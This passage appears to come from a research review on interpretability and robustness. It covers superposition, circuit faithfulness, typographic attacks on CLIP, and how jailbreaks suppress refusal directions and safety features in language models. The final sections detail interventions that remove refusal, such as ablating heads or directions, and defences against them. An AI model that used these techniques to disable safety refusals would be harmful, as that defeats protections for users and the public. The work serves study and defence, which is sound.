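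The stand-ins for superposition can also give conflicting results for the same networks. For example, an ordinary and a robust network might each have a layer with 100 dimensions. In the ordinary network, every photo activates the same 20 features equally, so the number of effective features, F, is 20. In the robust network, each photo activates only ten features, but these vary between photos, and the network uses 200 features equally often overall, so F is 200. An autoencoder with 16 active entries can represent all ten features of a photo in the robust network, but has to leave out some of the 20 in the ordinary one. The robust network would therefore appear to have less superposition when measured by reconstruction error, but ten times as much per neuron when measured by F. The reconstruction error would be misleading here, because 200 features do not fit into 100 dimensions without overlapping.

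The fourfold rise may not be an increase in superposition. Bereska and colleagues used dictionaries with four times as many entries as the layer has neurons, and F cannot exceed the number of entries. A layer whose count rose fourfold must therefore have started with at most one effective feature per neuron, and probably well below one, because F reaches its maximum only if every entry has exactly the same share. By their definition, the ordinary network had no superposition in that layer. Part or all of the rise may have filled unused capacity, which would not conflict with the idea that crowding makes a network vulnerable. The doubling on two-class tasks is harder to judge because Bereska and colleagues report it relative to the ordinary network, not as features per neuron.

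The autoencoders' settings are another possible cause. Bereska and colleagues' autoencoder minimises the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the sum of its activations. If adversarial training doubled the size of a layer's activations, the squared error would quadruple but the penalty would only double. The penalty would then matter half as much relative to the error, and the autoencoder would tend to use more entries for the same representation. Bereska and colleagues found that a weak penalty lets the count grow with the dictionary, because the autoencoder splits one feature into several. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations to guard against differences in scale, but Bereska and colleagues list no such step. Differences in scale could therefore produce a false rise in the count in some layers and a false fall in others. Any general faults of sparse autoencoders as measuring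 instruments would also affect both studies.

Neither result therefore refutes the other. The claim that adversarial training reduces superposition in every network lacks support outside the toy models. The late layers of the CIFAR-10 network are weak evidence against the superposition theory because they probably had spare capacity. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

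### Doubts about how common superposition is

All of these studies assume that image classifiers contain a good deal of superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, challenges some of the evidence for that assumption. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Gorton and Lewis did their study at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works.

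Much of the early case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

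Cammarata argues that neurons in InceptionV1's last layer look muddled because of architectural problems and weak tools. In a network with newer architectural components but the same size and training data, people could easily interpret 99–100% of that layer's neurons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks learned coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This would fit Bereska and colleagues' finding that narrow networks lose features under adversarial training, since a network with limited capacity could merge similar features instead of packing more of them into the same space.

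According to the summary in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, class vectors can still overlap. Suppose three neurons respectively detect dog-like faces, snow and forest, and nothing else. A network might represent "husky" as (0.71, 0.71, 0), combining the face with snow, and "wolf" as (0.71, 0, 0.71), combining it with forest. The two classes overlap by 0.5, although every neuron is easy to interpret and there are fewer classes than dimensions. An attack that lowers the "husky" score by weakening the face signal will also lower the "wolf" score. Some of the overlap that Stevinson and colleagues measured may therefore come from visual properties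 that the classes share. Their observation that "cat" lies closer to "dog" fits this explanation as well as superposition.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

To resolve the conflict over adversarial training, researchers could apply both autoencoder measures to the same networks. They could train ResNet-18s on 10, 100 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same image size and number of images, once normally and once adversarially with the same attacks. They would standardise the activations and use identical autoencoders. If the number of classes explains the conflict, adversarial training should increase the number of effective features in the last stage with ten classes and reduce it with 1,000. If it reduces the reconstruction error in both cases but increases the feature count with ten classes, the two measures are proxies for different things. If the increase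 disappears once the activations are standardised, it came from their scale.

This would still not establish whether superposition makes real classifiers vulnerable, because adversarial training changes many things at once. Bereska and colleagues propose instead building networks whose architecture limits superposition and then measuring their robustness. Stevinson and colleagues' bottleneck already does something like this for the last layer, with almost no effect on accuracy under attack. The key test is to reduce overlap in the earlier layers, without adversarial training and without losing accuracy on unaltered images. If superposition there is the main weakness, accuracy under a strong attack should rise far above the widest transformer's roughly 14%.

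Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 makes it possible to check the link between interpretability and robustness with less work. It has the same size and training data as the original, but its last layer is much easier to interpret. Attacking both networks would show whether the redesigned one is also more robust, without having been trained for robustness.

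## Circuit studies of robust models and of model errors

A sparse autoencoder can describe what a layer represents, but not how the network computes its answer, which circuit studies try to work out. If robust models are easier to interpret, their circuits might also be smaller. A circuit might explain why a model fails if it includes the parts that cause the mistake.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

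Most recent circuit studies examine transformers, the type of network used in language models. GPT-2 Small, an old and conveniently small language model, has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Because this input is a sum, researchers can change what one component contributes to another without changing the other contributions. They call the connection between two components an edge.

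A common test task is *indirect object identification* (IOI). After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara". Researchers usually measure success by how much higher the model scores "Sara" than "Courtney". They also run the model on a corrupted prompt, for example one with the names swapped, and then use *activation patching* to replace signals from one run with signals from the other. Edges in the proposed circuit carry signals from the clean prompt x, and all other edges carry signals from the corrupted prompt x̃. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the input to a component v as

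$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v}\left(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\right)$$

where r_u is the output of component u, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not.

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) goes through the edges one at a time and deletes those that hardly affect the output. This is slow, so edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Researchers can then keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects and measure the circuit's faithfulness:

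$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

Here Y is the average task score. If the full model scores 3 on clean prompts and −3 on swapped ones, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 90%.

The score also depends on what replaces the missing signals. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested an IOI circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Its faithfulness was 96% when the replacements were averages, but 64% when they came from individual prompts. A circuit's size is therefore only meaningful for a particular method and threshold, and the method may have missed a smaller circuit.

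### Matched ordinary and robust language models

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether adversarial training makes circuits smaller. The seven models in the main comparison all started from the same trained GPT-2 Small and continued training on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, one with ordinary training and six with adversarial training. Since words cannot change by a tiny amount, the attack used a ten-step PGD search to move the vectors representing the tokens by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of their average length. The robust models therefore learned to resist changes to these vectors that a user could not produce by typing.

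All seven models still solved IOI on at least 99.4% of prompts. Elimadi excluded two of the robust models because the ten-step attack hurt them noticeably more than a single-step attack, which suggested their robustness might be partly illusory. The main comparison used the most robust of the other four robust models. The attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary model.

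The robust model's representations were simpler. Sparse autoencoders with 12,288 features reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error than the ordinary model's. When Elimadi rescaled all activations to the same length, the difference grew to about 12%, so it did not come from the scale of the activations. At the important positions in the IOI prompts, 1,196 features were active in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi then used gradients to estimate each feature's influence on the task score. The 276 most influential features accounted for 90% of the total influence in the robust model, compared with 343 in the ordinary one. These are 23% and 21% of the active features, so the robust model used fewer features but did not concentrate its computation in a smaller fraction of them.

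Its circuits were not always smaller. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, and Elimadi used EAP-IG to find how many each model needed to reach a given faithfulness:

| Faithfulness reached | Edges needed, ordinary model | Edges needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only if it scores at least 85%. At 85%, the two models need equally many edges, and above it the robust model needs far fewer. The threshold matters so much because the ordinary model's faithfulness levels off. With 1,000 edges, the ordinary model reaches 87% and the robust one 91%, a small difference, but enough that only the robust model passes 90%. The ordinary model reaches only 91% even with 8,000 edges.

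The eightfold difference at 95% depends on the table's rule of counting the first circuit size that reaches the threshold. The robust model's faithfulness is 97% with 2,000 edges, but it falls to 92% with 4,000 before rising to 98% with 8,000. If a circuit also had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, half as many as the ordinary model instead of an eighth. The fourfold difference at 90% also holds under this stricter rule. But Elimadi tested only sizes that roughly double at each step, so the true ratio at 90% could be anywhere between about two and eight.

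The other three robust models that passed the check also needed fewer edges than the ordinary model at both 90% and 95%, and so did a robust model trained on a different collection of web text. But each collection had only one ordinary model for comparison, so if the main one was unusual, the comparisons with all four robust models would be affected. Elimadi did not measure how much circuits vary between ordinary training runs, and used only 200 prompts to find each circuit.

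A network with simpler representations need not have a smaller circuit, because an autoencoder's feature count describes one point in the network, while circuit size depends on connections throughout it. For example, one network might represent the repeated name with a single clean feature to which 30 heads each contribute a little. Another might use three overlapping features, each produced by one head. The first would have fewer features but a larger circuit. A network may also contain backup components that take over when others are removed. Elimadi looked for these, but the circuits in that test had only 10 to 14 components and were far from faithful, so the test was inconclusive about whether backups explain the difference in circuit size.

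The study gives qualified support to the idea that robust models are easier to interpret, since a nearly complete account of IOI in them requires examining fewer connections. It does not explain why these models resist attacks or why some attacks still succeed, because Elimadi extracted the circuits using unattacked prompts that the models almost always got right.

### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

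Faithfulness is an average, so when a model is rarely wrong, a circuit can score highly without making any of the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored circuits separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit had to give the model's own answer, including the same wrong one. GPT-2 Small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 IOI prompts. With averages in place of the missing signals, four kinds of circuit agreed with the model as follows:

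| How the circuit was found | Size | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep (average of three circuits) | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

IOI has only two possible answers, so a circuit that does not repeat the model's mistake gives the correct name. The handmade circuit is therefore right on about 85% of the prompts where the model is wrong, and it solves the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. If the model wrongly answers "Courtney" and a developer wants to know why, this circuit will usually answer "Sara". Studying the circuit will not reveal the cause of the error, because the cause is in a part of the model that the circuit leaves out.

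The other tasks gave mixed results. In a small model that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, a handmade circuit reproduced 77.1% of correct answers but only 35.8% of mistakes. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on multiple-choice science questions. Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the harder questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced only 54.4% of its mistakes on new questions, compared with 80.3% of its correct answers. The rarity of mistakes alone therefore does not explain why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers.

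Some mistakes may be hard to reproduce because the model nearly chose another answer, and a small disturbance can reverse a close decision. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, some of the gaps on the science questions disappeared. On IOI, however, the handmade circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the mistakes.

Giving the model's mistakes half the weight when searching for an IOI circuit raised the circuit's agreement with the model on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. The model errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so the new circuit disagreed with it far more often overall. Adding missing parts to the handmade circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore at particular prompt positions and made 63 additions. On new prompts,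 agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Comparable random additions reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

They then traced how the additions produced the wrong name. In the handmade circuit, *inhibition heads* detect the repeated name and make later *name movers* less likely to copy it. The circuit does not use the object, such as "bone", which is reasonable because the object does not determine who receives it, but the object still affects the model. The additions had reproduced 137 mistakes. For 120 of them, the changed signals from the inhibition heads to the name movers were enough to make the original circuit output the wrong name. When the researchers replaced the information from the object with that from the word "snack", the circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they made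 the same replacement but kept the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

This comes close to explaining a failure. An irrelevant word weakens the mechanism that should prevent the model from repeating a name, and changing the information from that word often corrects the answer. Zhang and colleagues do not know why "bone" has this effect. They studied mistakes on ordinary prompts, not deliberate attacks, but an attack might exploit the same kind of side influence, and a circuit chosen only for its average performance could omit it. In an example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit with a proven guarantee over a range of perturbed images kept an image filter that a circuit found by sampling had dropped.

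### An early search for vulnerable components

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already combined circuits with a search for failures. They used a task from their earlier paper *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), where GPT-2 Small must complete "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O". Patching showed that three attention heads mattered most. They then used gradients to search for a third word that would make the model fail, and collected 1,000 such prompts. Words beginning with A or S were heavily overrepresented. The search could replace "Officer" with any single-token noun, so it found difficult prompts rather than small changes that preserve the right answer.

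To find the source of these failures, García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated how much each head's output raised or lowered the score of each letter. Head 10.10 (the tenth head of the tenth layer, counting from zero) contributed most to the mistakes, because it favoured Q when the correct letter was A or S. The researchers did not find out why it favours Q, or show that changing the head would correct the mistakes without harming other answers. Changing it could well have side effects, since the handmade IOI circuit includes the same head as a backup name mover.

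### Written words that override a picture

Circuit analysis has gone further with *typographic attacks* on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with a text description of each possible label. It also learns to read, so writing on a photo can override what the photo shows. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because "Goose" is written across the picture. The added text is easy to see and does not change the correct label.

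CLIP's image model is usually a vision transformer with an extra *class token* that gathers information from all the patches into a summary of the image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify the word written in an image from this token. The probes did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and were over 99% accurate at the end. Information about the pictured object built up more gradually. A few attention heads attended unusually strongly to patches containing text. Blocking some of these heads from writing to the class token raised accuracy on attacked photos by about 17 to 22 percentage points across five model sizes, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photos of the same classes by less than one point.

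They also gradually shifted the heads' attention. Attacks became more effective as more attention went to the image patches, and less effective as more went to the class token itself. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the heads carry the written word into the summary CLIP uses to choose a label.

Żukowska and colleagues looked for the connections involved as well as the heads. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision transformers. To find the circuit behind an attack, they compared the same photos with and without the written word. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average direction v in which the text shifted its output. They then steered the model by removing part of that direction from the component's output h:

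$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max\left(0,\frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and the maximum ensures that the correction applies only when the output points in the direction of the text. They tested large text, many small pieces of text and text around the border of the photo, using 13 words that had worked well as attacks:

| Measure | Large text | Small text | Text around the border |
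|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, before and after steering | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked photos | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on unaltered photos | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength that cut successful attacks by 90%, so the first row mainly shows that they reached their target, and the accuracies are more informative. Steering against large text recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered photos, but steering against text around the border reduced accuracy on unaltered photos by more than seven percentage points. Steering an equally large set of edges outside the circuit did not reduce successful attacks until the model's accuracy was deteriorating badly, so the effect depends on which edges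 are steered.

This control gave a less favourable result in another experiment, which inserted words for weapons into captions. The model wrongly matched harmless images with these captions 11.7% of the time. Steering the circuits for recognising weapons reduced this to about 5%, while steering random edges reduced it to about 9%. Roughly two-fifths of the improvement therefore did not require finding the circuit.

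The circuits also vary with the photos used to find them. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the circuit that recognises a given class, using different photos of that class, two circuits typically shared 60–80% of their combined edges. They attribute this to redundancy, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job. A successful intervention therefore shows that a circuit is one effective place to block an attack, but other routes may remain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the instability of discovered circuits with formal guarantees.

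Liu and colleagues identified text-reading heads without labelled images. They trained a separate dictionary of features for each head and looked for heads whose features responded to patches with text, or to photos that otherwise had little in common. On the benchmark where their method helped most, suppressing these heads raised average accuracy across five CLIP sizes from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for Dyslexify. On another benchmark, both methods reached 70.9%. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the accuracy lost on unaltered photos from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the first benchmark to 76.8%.

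These studies explain typographic attacks better than García-Carrasco and colleagues explained the preference for Q. They identify what in the image causes the mistake and which heads pass it on, and blocking those heads often restores the right answer. They do not fully explain how the heads recognise letters or why a word outweighs the object. The models had not been adversarially trained, so the results do not explain why adversarial training leaves some weaknesses.

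It is also unclear how well the repairs would withstand an attacker who knows about them. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because gradients cannot optimise the addition of text. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as Square Attack does with random changes to pixels. The circuit also suggests that Dyslexify might fail in systems such as LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model. Dyslexify protects only the class token, and Hufe and colleagues warn that such systems also read the image patches, where the written word remains available.

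## Interventions on refusal in safety-trained language models

Writing "Goose" across a photo of a cat changes CLIP's answer even though the photo still shows the same cat. Similarly, a jailbreak surrounds or rewords a harmful request so that a safety-trained language model answers instead of refusing. Researchers can weaken or strengthen parts of an open model and see whether it starts or stops refusing, so refusal is a good test of whether interpretability can explain a safety failure and help prevent it.

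### Jailbreaks compared with adversarial examples

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a rewrite of a request that turns refusal into compliance without changing the request's objective. This closely matches the definition of an adversarial example.

The comparison with images is limited because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts. This is why Elimadi perturbed token vectors instead of words. Attackers also don't have to keep their changes small. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code and other languages among the forms that jailbreaks take. Defenders therefore have no equivalent of the ball of radius ε within which to find a worst case to train against. They test a model on known kinds of attack without knowing what share of all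 possible rewordings these represent.

Success is also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, because it depends on a judgment about whether an answer is harmful. Swain and Dutta used a language model as the judge and compared it with two others. Pairs of judges agreed on 94–97% of jailbreak successes, but for one of the tested models, Gemma-2-2B, they agreed on only 86–91% of refusals. A difference of one or two percentage points between defences may therefore depend on the judge.

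### The refusal direction and its revisions

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended heavily on a single direction in activation space. Researchers usually estimate this *refusal direction* from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested six kinds of text-only jailbreak and found that all six reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

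Later work complicated this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

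The refusal direction also depends on the kind of request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal. Their directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, but steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

In some models, no single direction is enough to control refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports removing three candidate directions from GPT-OSS-20B, one at a time. One removal reversed 4% of refusals, another reversed none, and the third stopped 88% but only by making the output incoherent. Models trained on the same data can also differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), twelve models differed only in their random seeds, yet no single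 layer and token position met the criteria for a refusal direction in all of them.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that refusal often ends up in a few dimensions because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words, which concentrates their training updates in a few directions. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, more varied openings could spread the updates out and make refusal harder to remove. On this account, the single direction is a side effect of repetitive training data, and developers could avoid it.

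### Signals of harm during a successful attack

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for signs of detection in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, which left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

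Attacks changed how much the outputs of individual attention heads contributed to the refusal direction, as measured in roughly the first half of the network. In Llama 3, attacks weakened the contribution of 21 heads, mostly in the earliest layers, and strengthened that of 17, mostly in the middle layers. In Llama 2, they weakened the contribution of 20 heads and strengthened that of 19.

Yin and colleagues then gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused without intervention, and pushed the outputs of the vulnerable early heads away from refusal. With this change, Llama 3 answered 99.5% of the requests and Llama 2 answered 83.7%. When the researchers did the same to the same number of random heads, the models answered only 4.0% and 10.2%. Interfering with a few heads is therefore enough to prevent refusal, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real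 attacks may also work in other ways.

The middle layers stayed active along the refusal direction during successful attacks, though their average activity was 28% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama 3 and 44% lower in Llama 2. Suppressing the strengthened attention heads reduced the remaining activity by only 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2, so most of it must come from other parts of the model.

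It is less certain that this signal represents harm. Yin and colleagues traced the heads' activity back to individual tokens and found that the words of the harmful request affected the weakened and strengthened heads about equally. The difference came from the attacker's added wording, which strongly activated the strengthened heads. These heads may be responding to suspicious phrasing as well as to a harmful request.

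### Safety features that other features hold down

A safety feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for it, or because other features prevent it from becoming active. Swain and Dutta tried to tell these cases apart. They used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that describe how an MLP turns its input into its output. On a typical prompt, about 99% of the features in a transcoder are inactive. For each feature f, Swain and Dutta calculated the total suppression

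$$\gamma_f=\sum_{s}|w_{s\to f}|\,a_s$$

where s runs over the active features with a negative connection to f, w is the strength of that connection and a is the suppressing feature's activation.

Researchers selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five models with one to eight billion parameters. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates were necessary for at least one refusal, meaning that the model answered when that feature was switched off. Switching off the most influential feature, in Gemma-3-4B-IT, reversed 82.5% of the refusals they tested it on.

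Next, the researchers had a language model reword refused requests, without changing what was being requested, until the target model answered. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined lost 18% to 60% of their activation, and the suppression acting on those six rose to 1.9 to 3.3 times its earlier level. The other four features became more active.

Swain and Dutta tested whether suppression alone can stop a refusal by multiplying the activations of the suppressing features by eight without changing the prompt. The safety features' activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into answers. Amplifying random active features in the same layers by the same factor lowered the safety features' activation by 6% and reversed 5% of refusals, so it is unlikely that merely disturbing the layers' activations caused the effect.

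Restoring a feature worked much less well. Swain and Dutta took 182 successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B and set one safety feature back to its activation on the refused request. The model refused again in only 27 cases (14.8%). They infer that refusal depends on several features, so losing one can be enough to stop it, but restoring one does not make up for the others. However, they used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been trained to be a safe assistant, and its refusals often consist of changing the subject or repeating the prompt. The same test on the safety-trained models would be more convincing.

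Their method of ranking features is also flawed. It multiplies how strongly prompts drive a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how many refusals depend on it. The first two are measured relative to the average, so when both are below average, the two negative values give a positive product. Six of the ten top-ranked features in Gemma-3-4B-IT are driven and suppressed less than average. The interventions do not depend on this ranking and are better evidence.

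### Looking for the path that an attack takes

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the circuit with which Llama-2-7B-Chat agrees to a jailbroken request. They used 100 attack prompts and a method that learns which connections to keep. The resulting circuit contained 5% of the model's 1.6 million connections, or about 80,000. They removed it while the model produced the first token of its answer, then let the intact model continue. As a control, they started the answer with a random token:

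| How the answer began | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, broader set of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random first token | 28% | 30% |
| Without a circuit fitted to one token of the answer | 36% | 54% |
| Without a circuit fitted to three tokens of the answer | 48% | 80% |

In the control, almost any disturbance of the first word brought back nearly a third of the refusals. Removing the circuit may work similarly, by preventing the model from starting with a word of agreement. Without the circuit, the model often began with the same repetitive tokens whatever the request, and its full answers were nonsense. Removing an equally large random set of connections would have tested whether this particular circuit matters.

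Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each active feature influences later ones. Wagle and colleagues compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. Only four of the attacks succeeded. Success correlated with *rerouting*, the change in the strength of the main paths through the graph (r = 0.46, p = 0.010), but not with the number of suppressed features (r = −0.13). They concluded that successful jailbreaks bypass safety mechanisms rather than switching them off.

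The data cannot support this conclusion. A harmless prompt gives a model no reason to refuse, so its safety features would probably already be inactive, and an attack could not suppress them further. The suppression count was zero in 23 of the 30 pairs. Swain and Dutta avoided this problem by comparing an attack with a refused version of the same request.

The rerouting result is also fragile because it is based on only four successful attacks. In 500 further pairs of prompts on unrelated topics, the two graphs never shared a path and the measure was always zero. Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three features that each successful attack had activated most, but all four attacks still worked. This fits the idea that many features contribute to a jailbreak, but the researchers may also have chosen the wrong features.

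### One direction, one circuit or many features

Most of this work suggests that a model often still represents a request as harmful while complying with it. Zhao and colleagues' separate harmfulness direction is direct evidence of this, and the surviving activity that Yin and colleagues found also supports it. Swain and Dutta's results are consistent with this, since a feature suppressed by other features may still receive a signal from the request. Neither Mehrbod's team nor Wagle's tested whether the model represents harm.

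The accounts differ on where refusal takes place, but they conflict less if many components contribute to one direction. Suppose that ten features each add 1 to the activation along the refusal direction, and that the model refuses only if the total reaches 10. Switching off any one feature stops the refusal. If an attack suppresses five of them, restoring one raises the total only from 5 to 6, and the model still doesn't refuse. Removing the direction deletes all ten contributions. Refusal in this model depends on both a single direction and many features, so researchers could correctly report either.

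This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing one direction did not work in GPT-OSS-20B. Labunets's results suggest that the number of directions depends on how developers train a model to refuse, so different models may need different explanations.

### What latent adversarial training changes

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations instead of its prompts. In the targeted version that Chen and colleagues describe, the search for a perturbation δ tries to make a harmful answer to a request x likely, and training then makes a refusal likely despite the perturbation:

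$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\lambda}\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x,\,h+\delta),\qquad \min_\theta\;-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x,\,h+\delta^*)$$

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and λ sets the size of the perturbation. A second term usually keeps the answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The method reintroduces the size limit that prompts lack, but nobody knows which prompts would produce activations within it.

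In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and calculated how much of the variation in the differences lay in two directions. The share was 74% after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after adversarial training on the token vectors.

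Abbas and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each model, estimating it from that model's own activations. Of 520 harmful requests, the model with latent adversarial training still refused 16.9%, the original model 20.4%, and the model trained on token vectors 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but latent adversarial training clearly protected refusal less well than training on token vectors. The latent-trained model's refusal direction was also the most damaging when they removed it from the other two models.

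In this experiment, latent adversarial training made refusal easier to describe but no harder to remove for someone with access to the model's activations. Robust image classifiers are often easier to interpret, but here the simpler representation also made it clearer to an attacker what to remove. The evidence comes from one small model, and Abbas and colleagues did not test attacks that use only prompts.

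### Defences and wrongly refused requests

Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal *fail-open* because suppressing one direction is often enough to make the model comply, even when other features contribute to refusal. Their defence finds a refusal direction, removes it from the activations, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction, removes both, and trains again, continuing for ten rounds.

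In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to only 1%. The share rose to 97% when the researchers had removed only the latest direction in each round. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, so the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in some way that directions do not describe.

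The table shows Coalson and Hong's results averaged over five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. DeepRefusal is an earlier defence that trains the model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is removed at random layers and tokens.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Refused harmless requests that sound harmful | Refused ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 28.4% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
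| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 5.8% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% |

The new method's advantage over latent adversarial training in stopping attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.051). Knowing about refusal directions seems to have helped more in reducing mistaken refusals, since the new method refused about half as many harmless requests that sound harmful as latent adversarial training did. It still refused such requests nearly three times as often as the original models did. The comparison may also be biased in the new method's favor, because its training data included 200 prompts from the same collection as the 50 test prompts.

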